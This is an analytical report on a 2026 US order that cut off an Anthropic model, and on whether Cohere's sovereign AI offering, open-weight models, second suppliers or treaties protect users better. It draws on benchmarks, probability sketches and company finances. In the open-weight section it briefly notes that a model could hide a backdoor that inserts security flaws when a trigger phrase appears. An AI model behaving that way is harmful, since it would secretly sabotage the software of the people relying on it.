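| Qwen 3.8 27B | Yes | 52 (17 August) | – |

The May and June scores are the fairest comparison with what the order withdrew, because they are less than three weeks apart. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports a score of 37 for Command A+, in line with Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. Fable 5 scored 64.9, and Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company, about five points behind.

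The Decoder calculated that Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 5.7%, which puts Opus 4.8 at about 61. A customer who lost Fable 5 on 12 June therefore dropped less than four points by falling back on Opus 4.8, but would have dropped 28 by switching to Command A+.

The gap looks even wider on the new scale, where Command A+ scores 6 and Fable 5.2 scores 65. This is because the tests are harder and Anthropic has released better models since May, not because Command A+ has become worse. Other open-weight models have also moved ahead of it. Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* gives a median score of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. As Willison (2026) reported in August, the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the old scale with about an eighth as many parameters as Command A+.

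Fable 5 was four points behind Fable 5.1 in September, so it would probably score in the 40s on the new scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, scores 46, and its developer published the weights in November. So within five months of the order, anyone with enough machines could run a model about as good, on this index, as Fable 5, the public model that Lutnick had restricted, but they could not get one from Cohere.

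### What the index measures

The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the knowledge-work tests, models carry out office projects, use business software and reason about professional documents. In one coding test, models make changes to real open-source software and are graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. The science tests include research-level physics problems.

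Some of these tests are all or nothing. In that coding test, an attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, however good the rest is. A model that completes most of every task can therefore score almost nothing, so a score of 6 doesn't mean Command A+ is a tenth as useful as a model that scores 60.

One clear strength of Command A+ is that it seldom makes things up. In May it ranked first on a measure of avoiding invented answers, with 86%, but it answered only 9% of the same test's knowledge questions correctly. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 13 wrong and mostly declined to answer the other 78. The new index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this kind of test and 5% to avoiding invention. If the May results still hold, they account for about five of the model's six points, leaving roughly one for everything else.

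The index leaves out several things that Cohere's customers care about, including how well a system searches a company's private files. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists tests of multilingual knowledge and of reasoning over long medical texts, but these don't count towards the score.

The index score also excludes running cost, which the company publishes separately. Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per index task at its highest effort setting. At its lowest setting it costs $0.98 and scores 35, so customers with easy work can also buy an American model cheaply. Command A+ finishes an index task in 3.5 minutes, compared with a median of 13.5 minutes for similar open-weight models. It is listed as free on Cohere's own service, but a hospital that ran it privately would pay for chips, electricity and technicians.

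### Summarising records and searching files

The German hospital that wants summaries of patient records needs a model that won't add a false diagnosis. Command A+'s limited factual recall matters much less, because the facts are already in the records. Command A+ may well be good enough for this job. Its results on invented answers are encouraging, though they come from general-knowledge questions, which are a different task from summarising a document.

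The hospital could test this itself by giving a few hundred old records to Command A+ and to an American model, then asking doctors to check the summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. If Command A+ missed no more allergies and invented no more diagnoses than the American model, its low index score wouldn't matter to the hospital. Artificial Analysis also has a Decision Index, which is closer to routine office work than its main index. It includes 1,500 documents, such as résumés, invoices and research papers, from which a model must extract facts and make decisions. A bank choosing between suppliers could ask Cohere for its results on those tests.

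Searching files depends partly on a different kind of model, called an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that software can find passages with a similar meaning even when they use different words. Search quality matters because even Fable 5.2 will summarise the wrong contract if that is the one a bank's search finds. Cohere's *Embed 5* describes the company's newest embedding models as state of the art for multilingual and financial documents, among others. This is Cohere's own claim, but search is a real part of what the company offers, and the Intelligence Index doesn't measure it.

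Language support is another possible advantage. Cohere says Command A+ covers 48 languages, up from 23 in its earlier models. It also reported better results in translation and on a mathematics test in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, for which it used its own translation.

The case is weaker for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without supervision. Cohere's North platform is designed to give agents such work, and the index includes several tests of it. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 85% on a telecoms test, up from 37% for Cohere's previous generation, and 25% on a difficult agentic coding test, up from 3%. It also found that the model trailed the newest Chinese open-weight models in agentic coding and general intelligence. This matters less to a ministry that wants summaries than to one that wants agents to process applications from start to finish.

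OPM Wire, a Canadian finance blog critical of Cohere, argues that governments do the public a disservice when they favour a supplier with lower-quality models. It points out that Cohere doesn't appear on leaderboards of what people spend on AI. Rankings based on online use would miss much of Cohere's business, because nobody outside a private network can count its requests. But the objection about quality is right wherever staff need the better model. A government that gave its programmers Command A+ for the sake of sovereignty would give them a worse tool every working day to protect them from a cut-off that has happened once.

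### Finding flaws before attackers do

Security work is different because a defender competes with an attacker. If a defender's model finds a flaw first, engineers can repair it before anyone exploits it. A model that was excellent a year ago may be too weak if attackers have a newer one.

Canada had a suitable model, Mythos, for a few days before the ban. BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* reports that Anthropic gave Canada access earlier in June, when only a small list of countries, companies and organisations had it. The natural user was the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal agency that helps to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. If its analysts had begun using Mythos 5 to check the software that runs a power grid, they would have had to stop on the evening of 12 June, before they had finished.

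They could have continued with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which also found the flaws described in Amazon's report in Anthropic's tests. But those flaws were minor and already known, so finding them is weak evidence that a model could find the serious, unknown flaws the agency would be looking for.

Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can say exactly how much Canada lost. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, notes that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. OpenAI's next model was not an available substitute, because it went to only about 20 companies in late June. On the public evidence, nothing Canada could buy that weekend was a proven replacement for Mythos 5, and Command A+ was not a serious candidate.

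Ordinary security teams lost less than the headlines suggested. Fable 5's classifiers were already sending the teams' requests about hacking, including many of their most sensitive questions, to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. The June order did the most damage to security work at organisations with access to Mythos 5.

On 15 October, four months after the ban, Cohere announced a proposed agreement to buy AISLE, which builds systems that find and repair previously unknown flaws in critical software without human direction. Cohere plans to use the acquisition to launch a product called Cohere Cyber. A specialised system can partly make up for a weaker language model, for example by running the software to check each suspected flaw and then testing the repair. Such a system could also work inside a private network, which would suit an agency that doesn't want to show its code to a foreign company.

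The Canadian agency should ask which language model AISLE's system uses before relying on it. If the system sends code to a hosted American model, another order could disable it too. If it uses Command A+, the agency would want to see how well it performs. Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, launched in September, would be a suitable test because it measures how well AI agents find and fix flaws. A good result would strengthen Cohere's case more than the purchase does.

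### A hundredth of the computing power

Frosst presents Cohere's difference from its rivals as a choice. CEOInterviews quotes him as saying that Cohere is "building ROI, not AGI", meaning a return on investment for its customers rather than artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual work. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*, he says Cohere spends "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors, which is consistent with his claim that it trains competitive models with a hundredth of its rivals' computing power.

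These are the company's own figures, but the size of its models makes them plausible. Engineers often estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. Command A+ uses 25 billion parameters at once. If Cohere trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, training would have taken about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a fortieth of 10^26, the threshold in the old AI Diffusion Rule, and could be a hundredth of the computation used to train a larger rival model.

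The claim that Cohere's models are "competitive" is doubtful. In May, Command A+ matched a small Anthropic model but was far behind the large ones. Training a weaker model for much less money is a sensible business decision, and it lets customers run Command A+ on two chips, but it doesn't show that Cohere has found a cheap way to make a model like Fable 5.

According to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*, Cohere expects October's financing to support its ambition to build frontier models as an alternative to those of the leading American and Chinese companies. This ambition is hard to reconcile with the idea that its customers don't need such models. Cohere can serve those customers and still build frontier models if its current products pay for better ones, but investors and governments are then backing a future model that nobody has tested.

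### Second-tier countries and "frontier fatalism"

The case for building that model starts from a fear of falling behind. If the best models speed up scientific research, weapons design and AI development, countries that have them will move further ahead each year, while the others get older models on terms they don't set. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world already has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

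Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, applied this argument to warfare after the order. Nolan quotes him as saying that the most capable models in drones and cyber security were now "the fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare." Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, was more concerned about political power and warned against a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world."

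Gomez has a similar fear, and his June article was headlined as a choice for G7 leaders between sovereign AI and "digital serfdom". The phrase "frontier fatalism" comes from the headline of Dina's report on the October financing. Judging by Gomez's other arguments, it means the belief that the United States and China have already won, so other countries should buy leading models instead of trying to build them. French Tech Journal reports his answer, which is that several democracies should be among the leaders in AI, and that the country with the second most powerful models should be a democracy, which it currently isn't.

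Oxford professor Sandra Wachter doubts that closing the gap with American models is worth the cost if they are only a few percentage points better. She told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller and more efficient models, which need less electricity and smaller data centres, and form alliances with like-minded countries. She thinks the fear of being left behind "plays into the hands of the people that are developing those technologies".

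Fable 5's price supports her argument. It cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 for a gain of 5.7%. By late July, Artificial Analysis had found that Anthropic's newer Opus 5 cost less per task than Fable 5, and by 1 September it also scored Opus 5 higher on the index, by 63 to 62. A country that had spent billions in June to match Fable 5 would have been aiming for a model that Anthropic had surpassed by the end of the summer.

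But a small gap can result from easy tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced its harder index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Models that look almost equal on familiar tasks can differ widely on difficult ones, and finding unknown flaws in a power grid's software is difficult. Wachter's argument is strong for hospitals and tax offices but weaker for cyber defence. It also doesn't support Command A+ in particular, which was 28 points behind Fable 5, a much larger gap than she had in mind.

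### Who gains from switching

Cohere's models are a better substitute for users with less need of a frontier model, but the June order also did less harm to those users. The German hospital could probably produce its summaries with Command A+, but Opus 4.8 remained available throughout June, so the hospital would have had no interruption. The Canadian cyber agency lost a model it could not replace, and Cohere had nothing comparable to sell it.

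The hospital might still have a good reason to buy. If a broader American order also covered Opus 4.8 and its rivals, a hospital that relied on hosted access would lose its summaries, but a private copy of Command A+ would keep producing them. The US government has never issued an order like that. Buying from Cohere would protect the hospital from a much broader order than the one in June, and the loss of Fable 5 for 18 days is only weak evidence of how likely such an order is.

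## Would several suppliers, open models or a treaty protect users better?

The last premise of Cohere's case is that no cheaper option protects users as well. The table compares Cohere's private deployment with the main alternatives, some of which only governments can arrange.

| Protection | Cut-offs it survives | Cost | Capability it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second American supplier | One company's failure, or an order against one company | A spare account and regular testing | Close to the best |
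| A second supplier from another country | The same, and an order against all American suppliers | A spare account and more testing | Usually well below the best |
| An open-weight model on the user's own machines | Any order against a supplier | Chips, electricity and technicians | That of the best model downloaded so far |
| A Cohere model on the user's own machines | Any order against a supplier, unless Cohere ends the licence | The same, plus Cohere's fees | Below the best open-weight models |
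| A treaty | Only orders that Washington has promised not to issue | Concessions in trade talks | The best, if the promise holds |
| Computing shared among allies | A long loss of American models, once the allies have their own | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Unknown for several years |

### Two suppliers, one government

A second supplier helps only if the same event doesn't disable both. When one event disables several parts of a system at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A hospital with two generators has little protection against a flood if both are in the basement.

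Nobody knows the real probabilities, but an illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that in a given period each government has a 5% chance of cutting off its own companies' customers, and each company has a 10% chance of failing by itself, perhaps through bankruptcy or a long technical breakdown. Suppose also that these events are independent.

- **One supplier.** The customer keeps its service only if neither the government nor the company fails it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. It loses the service 14.5% of the time.
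- **Two American suppliers.** The customer loses both if Washington acts (5%), or if Washington doesn't act but both companies fail (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10, or just under 1%). The total is about 6%.
- **One American and one Canadian supplier.** Each has a 14.5% chance of being unavailable, and 0.145 × 0.145 is about 2%.

A third American supplier would reduce the 6% risk only to about 5.1%, because the 5% risk from Washington remains however many American suppliers the customer uses.

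The 2% figure assumes that an American order would not affect the Canadian supplier, but Cohere uses American chips and its ordinary hosted service runs on Google's cloud. If half of all American orders also disabled the Canadian supplier, the customer would lose both suppliers about 4.2% of the time. If every order did, the figure would be 6.4%, slightly worse than with two American suppliers, because the Canadian company would also be exposed to orders from the Canadian government.

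If both suppliers relied on the same chips, the 2% figure would become less reliable mostly over several years, because a ban wouldn't stop chips that were already installed. Both suppliers could go down on the same evening if they shared an American cloud.

In June, a second American supplier was enough for almost everyone, because the order covered only Anthropic's models. But after OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, the newest models from both companies were hard to get for the same reason. A second American supplier is therefore less useful to a customer who needs the newest model than to one who can use any good model.

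Switching also takes work. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) quotes Mark Boost, who runs the London cloud company Civo, on the "sovereignty tax" British companies face when they leave American clouds, which includes incompatible systems and fees for moving data out. Boost sells a British alternative. These problems apply mostly to companies that move everything. Replacing only the language model is easier, because the software only exchanges text with it, but instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. A hospital could send 1% of its records to a second supplier throughout the year, so that its staff would know how well the replacement worked before they needed it.

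### Open-weight models as a fallback

A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't need the supplier for daily operation. The licence is often free, but the customer still has to pay to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3 model. At an assumed price of US$30,000 each, they would cost about US$1.9 million before networking and electricity. Command A+ needs only two chips in its compressed form, but is much weaker.

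The customer also needs people who can install, secure and test the model, and repair it at any hour. A large bank already has them, but a small clinic probably doesn't. The clinic could use a cloud company that runs open-weight models for many customers. That brings back some of the risk of being cut off, since a government could order the cloud company to stop serving it, but the clinic could then run the same model on a different cloud.

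Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. By November, the best of them was roughly level with Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index. Customers who want to avoid Chinese models can use others, such as those from the French company Mistral. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 (*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026), but they were 16 months old by December 2026.

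The objections to Chinese models depend on how a customer uses them. If the model runs on a Chinese company's servers, the Chinese government could demand the data or stop the service, so the customer still depends on a foreign government. If a hospital instead runs a downloaded copy on a disconnected machine, the model can't send patient records to China, and nobody there can turn it off. The copy could still have a hidden behaviour, such as inserting security flaws into software when a certain phrase appears, and engineers could miss it because they can't read a model's weights as they would read ordinary source code. Some Chinese models also follow their government's line on political subjects. A hospital can check a model's summaries against the original records, but an agency that lets a model write code for a power grid would find that code much harder to check.

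Customers may also face outside pressure to avoid Chinese models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that regulators, security services and insurers will reject Chinese control systems in some critical infrastructure at any price. In July, reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models led defenders of such models to publish two joint statements. The same month, the United States refused to renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he worried that China could use Canada as a back door into the American market, according to Global News' *U.S. flags concerns over Canada’s ties to China*. A Canadian ministry that adopted a Chinese AI model might add to the quarrel, although Greer's complaint wasn't about AI models.

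For these reasons *Sovereign by necessity?* advises organisations to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them, rather than rely on a download site staying open. Storing the files is cheap, but the machines needed to run them are expensive.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on sovereign AI, proposes a way to keep the copy from becoming outdated. A country would take an open-weight model, train it further on its own material and repeat the process. The report argues that after a few rounds it would hardly matter who made the original. This would cost far less than training a model from scratch. The report also suggests that it could close the remaining gap with the best closed models, but that looks optimistic because Artificial Analysis's harder tests in October showed a wider gap. Further training might also fail to remove a hidden behaviour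 from the original model.

### Geist's proposal for a guarantee

Once Washington has withdrawn the newest American model, a Canadian company cannot get access to it through a second supplier or a downloaded model. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, wants Ottawa to negotiate for that access. In his July article *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, he argued that Canadians had worried so much about foreign access to their data that they overlooked the danger of losing access to the best AI. He doubted that Canada could outspend the American companies, and thought many organisations could not rely on open models alone.

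Geist proposed that Canada use the trade talks to demand a legal assurance that its firms would face the same security requirements as American ones, "with no exclusion based on nationality". If Washington refused, Canada should ask for priority over other allies. Canada has something to offer in return, because it shares intelligence through the Five Eyes and helps defend the continent through NORAD, the joint air-defence command.

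Equal treatment would not have kept Fable 5 available, since Americans lost access to it too. It might have helped Canadian organisations regain Mythos 5 in late June, when Lutnick approved a list of American institutions first. It could also have given Canadian companies a chance to be among the first 20 or so users of GPT-5.6.

The main weakness of such a promise is the national security exception that trade agreements usually contain. The current agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States allows each country to take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which leaves most of the judgement to that country. In 2025 the Trump administration cited national security when it put tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, although the agreement was in force. Lutnick's letter also relied on national security powers, so Washington could defend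 a similar order under the same exception.

Canadian negotiators could ask Washington for a narrower promise, either 60 days' notice before it cuts off existing Canadian users or a standing exemption for named agencies such as the cyber security centre. A government is more likely to keep a promise to give notice than a promise never to act. But if Washington broke its promise, a trade panel would take months to decide the case, and the June order lasted only 18 days.

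The talks collapsed on 21 August, after Geist wrote, and Carney promised to match new American tariffs "dollar for dollar" (*US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs*, Digital Journal, 2026). Accounts of the breakdown stress different American demands. *The 'red line' in U.S. trade talks that sets Canada apart* (Smith, 2026) points to a demand for a say in Canada's future trade deals. *They Already Had Almost Everything* (Appleton, 2026) describes a late request that Canada stop making Netflix show Canadian programmes, and quotes Greer's hope for "digital trade alignment". Any American promise on AI would therefore probably require concessions on Canadian regulation, as Geist acknowledged. Britain asked for an exemption in June but did not get one.

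### Exit plans in public contracts

A government can do more through its own contracts, which don't need another country's agreement. In Policy Options, Bruce Tong proposed a "minimum sovereignty test" for AI in critical public services, such as hospitals, tax collection and border control. Officials would ask whether they could audit sensitive data and either run the system under Canadian legal control or move it elsewhere. They would also ask whether the service would survive a price shock, a cyber attack or the supplier's withdrawal.

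A system that failed the test could still win the contract if it was much better than the alternatives. But the agency would have to set aside part of the contract's value to prepare for switching to another system, which Tong calls a portability reserve. Suppose a tax agency pays C$20 million for a fraud detector and reserves 5%. That C$1 million could pay for tests of a second model, tools to move the data and an annual rehearsal of the switch. The 5% is only an example, since Tong leaves the amount to Treasury Board officials.

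The rule would apply to suppliers of every nationality. Tong chose this design partly because Canada had withdrawn its digital services tax in 2025 to help trade talks with Washington, and he expected anything resembling a new tax on American companies to hinder talks again.

An exit plan needs another place to run the service, and Tong thinks electricity will limit how much computing capacity Canada can build. The provinces run the power systems, so he wants Ottawa to offer them capital and long-term demand in return for power and guaranteed access to computers. Under his proposal, if they reached no credible agreement within 18 months, the federal government would build enough capacity to keep essential services running in an emergency. That is a much smaller project than building a Canadian rival to Anthropic, and an installed Cohere model could be one of the systems that use the capacity.

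### Pooling money and computers

Few countries can afford to build advanced models alone. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers should build partnerships around their different strengths instead of seeking independence they can't achieve. Brookings proposes a more detailed plan for Europe, Japan and South Korea, which Canada might join later. Members would share large training runs, computers and testing, but each would control how it used the results.

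Brookings contrasts two European projects. Airbus, the aircraft maker, had a company responsible for delivery, a balance sheet and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European network of cloud and data services, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

Governments may find it easier to place binding orders than to arrange new subsidies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, while the bloc's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, would receive up to €10 billion of public money. International procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings wants governments to explore the security exceptions to those rules. If middle powers used them,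 they would be relying on the same kind of exception that weakens Geist's guarantee.

Brookings estimates that a credible programme, concentrated on robotics and industry, would still need several hundred billion dollars over several years. Private investors are supposed to add at least €20 billion to the gigafactories, the first of which won't open until about mid-2028. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Pooling also leaves participants dependent on American chips. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

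Canada has begun to share computers on a smaller scale. In October it joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a network with 14 supercomputers. Canadian researchers and businesses can apply for time on one in Germany, JUPITER (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canada is also planning its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme. These machines could help a university train a model, but they would be little use to a hospital that had just lost its AI supplier and needed a working replacement.

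### Should governments back a champion?

Gomez accepts the need for partners but wants governments to put their money into a few companies. Ottawa has followed that advice by promising to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. Riehl (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, calls this probably the largest federal equity investment ever in one private technology company, and three times the size of a federal fund with a similar purpose.

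Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, asked why Cohere needed public money. He told McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, that if the terms were good, private investors and Canada's large pension funds should have supplied it. His question is harder to dismiss because the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, calls the stake "a commercial investment". At the C$35.7 billion valuation, the full amount would buy roughly 4% of the company, too little to control it through votes alone. The state corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose the terms.

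*Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that AI minister Evan Solomon says equity stakes are part of a strategy to stop leading companies from leaving Canada. This partly answers Chambers, because a pension fund has no reason to pay extra to keep a company in Toronto. But like Jaxson Khan's argument for backing Cohere, it is a case for industrial policy.

Favouritism is another worry. Patrick Pichette, a former Cohere director, now runs the federal agency that is supposed to speed up the use of AI and direct public purchasing towards Canadian technology. Before his appointment, he urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion. He told MPs in November that he had left Cohere's board, would put his investments with one of its backers into a blind trust, and would leave decisions about the company to a colleague (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to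 Cohere*). Those steps reduce his personal conflict of interest, but the government still has one because it will own part of a company that competes for its contracts.

National champions can also duplicate one another's work. Brookings blames much of Europe's slow progress on governments competing over whose company will lead and where the computers will go. If Canada, France and Japan each paid for a similar general-purpose model, they could spend three times the cost of one and end up with models weaker than one they could download free from China.

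Gomez replies that small grants to many companies would fail. "If we try to spread our resources, it just won't work," he told Nolan. He has a good point about training, since ten companies with C$100 million each can't train a C$1 billion model unless they combine. Hemmadi (2026) reported that some members of the task force that advised Ottawa on its AI strategy also wanted the government to choose a few firms. Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne expects the state to play a larger part in creating champions, according to Nichols's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026).

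But Gomez's point is about how governments fund developers, while customers have the opposite problem of relying on too few suppliers. A country can concentrate its investment in one developer and still require its hospitals to keep a second supplier.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, want accountable public agencies, rather than a private company, to develop a fully open model. Taxpayers would get a model that nobody could withdraw, and no shareholder would profit from the government's preference for it. The agencies would still need enough money and engineers to compete with existing free models.

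### Which protection suits which user

An advertising agency needs little more than accounts with two American AI companies. If both services stopped working for a fortnight, its staff could write their own copy. Paying for a private installation of a model would make sense only if the agency had another reason, such as a client who demanded strict confidentiality.

The German hospital has more to lose. It could use a better, hosted American model for daily work while that is available and keep an installed model ready for emergencies, provided its staff practised switching. If it has skilled technicians, it might choose an open-weight model and pay nothing for the licence. If it doesn't, it could pay Cohere to install and support the fallback. Cohere would also suit a buyer that can't use Chinese models.

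A tax office should plan how it would leave a supplier before choosing one. Cohere could compete to provide the main system or the backup, on the same terms as other suppliers.

The Canadian cyber security centre has the hardest problem because it needs a model as good as the attackers'. A narrow agreement with Washington would help most while it lasted, and the centre could keep the strongest open-weight model it trusts as a backup in case the agreement fails. Cohere's security product might also become a backup if it does well in independent tests.

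## Did customers and governments act on the argument?

The Canadian government acted on the argument in October, when it agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. There is much less evidence that customers did. Cohere's sales rose quickly in 2026, but they were already rising before the June ban, and Anthropic's revenue also grew strongly in the months after it.

### A "huge number of inbounds"

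On Monday 15 June, three days after the order, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Bloomberg Tech that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds", meaning unsolicited enquiries. Riehl reports that some came from businesses that wanted to diversify their models and the software that manages them, and others from governments, mostly outside the United States and China, that were worried about losing access. Investors had also asked for advice. Augure, another Toronto AI company, said on LinkedIn that its emails and requests had also increased sharply since Fable 5 went offline.

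These statements are believable, because Axios also found companies rushing to switch to rival models that weekend. But neither company gave a number, no outsider checked the claims, and both companies benefit from looking popular. An enquiry also doesn't commit anyone to buying. A bank's technology chief who emailed five suppliers that Monday would have made five enquiries, and might have bought nothing once Fable 5 came back 16 days later.

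### What Cohere sold

Cohere says its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts, grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September, according to Dina. About 70% of that year had passed before Lutnick's order on 12 June. At a constant growth rate, Cohere's recurring revenue would already have almost doubled by then.

Cohere also says it has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. That implies only about 15 customers in autumn 2025, so part of the increase may come from a change in how Cohere counts them, or from customers of the companies it bought. Its named customers include Bell, the Royal Bank of Canada, TD Bank, Fujitsu and PwC. At least two, Bell and the Royal Bank, had signed up by October 2025.

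No contract that Cohere has announced since June appears to cite the order as a reason. The agreement with HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, is typical. HCLTech will help sell and install Cohere's products in Canada and Germany, starting with insurance, finance and manufacturing. EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the companies named no customers and gave no contract value or start dates. They emphasised control over data, a selling point long before customers lost access to Fable 5. So far the agreement is only a plan to look for sales, though it may produce some later.

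Customers seldom explain publicly why they chose a supplier, so the lack of such a contract doesn't prove the order had no influence. Public agencies would be the best place to look for evidence, since they often have to justify their purchases in writing.

Several of Cohere's largest deals since June, including those with Bell, Boost Run and Humain, supply Cohere with computing power. They suggest that Cohere expects to need many more machines, but it needs them to train new models as well as to serve customers.

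Cohere has also made four acquisitions in 2026, all in Europe, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (2026). These can bring Cohere new staff, products and customers, but Cohere is the one spending the money. A German company that became a Cohere customer because Cohere bought its supplier has not acted on Frosst's argument.

### Money from investors and Ottawa

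On 29 October Cohere announced the first part of a financing round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion, which would value the company at C$35.7 billion. It said the money would meet "surging global demand" for sovereign AI (Cohere, 2026). The company declined to say how much investors had already committed, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first part included "most of it".

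The C$35.7 billion figure includes the new money. Without it, Bloomberg put Cohere's value at US$20.5 billion, about three times its value a year earlier. Investors raised their valuation of Anthropic much more. Sacra, an investment research company, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the company was worth US$183 billion in September 2025. By November 2026 it was worth about eight times as much. Cohere's rise is therefore weak evidence that investors had accepted the case for sovereign AI, since they wanted shares in AI companies generally, including the one whose models Washington had shut off.

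Several of Cohere's backers also do business with it. Schwarz Group, which leads the round with US$600 million, plans to offer Cohere's products on its cloud. Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere uses. Bell is a customer and a data-centre partner, and its investment arm has now bought shares. These companies may be right about Cohere's prospects, but they have other reasons to want it to grow, so their investment is weak evidence of demand from independent customers.

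Ottawa's contribution of up to C$1.6 billion is nearly a quarter of the target. In return, Cohere promised to stay Canadian, according to Potter. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports Prime Minister Mark Carney as saying that Cohere "plans" to keep its headquarters in Canada, which is a weaker commitment because a company can change its plans. Cohere will also invest about US$1.2 billion in Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030, slightly more than Ottawa's maximum contribution of US$1.14 billion.

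Carney's stated reason for the investment is close to Cohere's argument. He said at the press conference that a very small number of companies in a very small number of countries had the most powerful AI systems. In June he had responded to the order by warning against relying on too few models. The investment is therefore the clearest case of a government acting on something like Frosst's warning. But buying shares in Cohere doesn't protect any public service from a cut-off. A public service such as a tax office is protected only if it installs a model it can keep running, and Ottawa could have paid for that without owning part of the supplier.

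### Anthropic's sales after the ban

If the ban had badly damaged confidence in Anthropic, the company's sales should have suffered. Its IPO filings include revenue for the quarters before and after the ban.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | US$4.7 billion | – |
| April to June | US$11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September | US$17.0 billion | 47% |

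Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which included all 18 days without Fable 5. That isn't surprising, because the model was three days old when the ban began and customers could still pay for Opus 4.8. Any loss of trust would be more likely to appear in the third quarter, after companies had had time to reconsider. Growth did slow sharply that quarter, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss.

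The slowdown has other possible explanations. Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about US$600 million compared with the second. Without the cuts, growth would have been about 52%, so they account for only a small part of the change. No company can keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter for long, and OpenAI was competing harder, having released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, described a shift back towards OpenAI among American companies by August. The order may also have contributed, but the revenue totals can't show how much.

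Other figures in Sacra's profile suggest that customers still trusted Anthropic. The value of its signed contracts for services not yet delivered rose from US$10.8 billion on 30 June to US$13.8 billion on 30 September. Customers who expected another shutdown soon would have been reluctant to commit further.

Anthropic told investors that the problem could recur. Its prospectus warned that actions like the June restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning is weak evidence of what customers did, because companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out.

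Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. On 19 November the company sold 980 million at US$83 each and raised about US$81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale. The price rose 17% that day, which valued Anthropic at about US$1.75 trillion, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In late May, two weeks before the order, private investors had valued it at US$965 billion.

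FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) had forecast a value of about US$1.1 trillion. Its forecaster thought the ban had made very bad outcomes more likely but had barely changed the central estimate, and that most of the damage disappeared once Commerce lifted the order. The high price doesn't show that the danger of another order has passed, because an investor can expect one and still think the company will make a lot of money.

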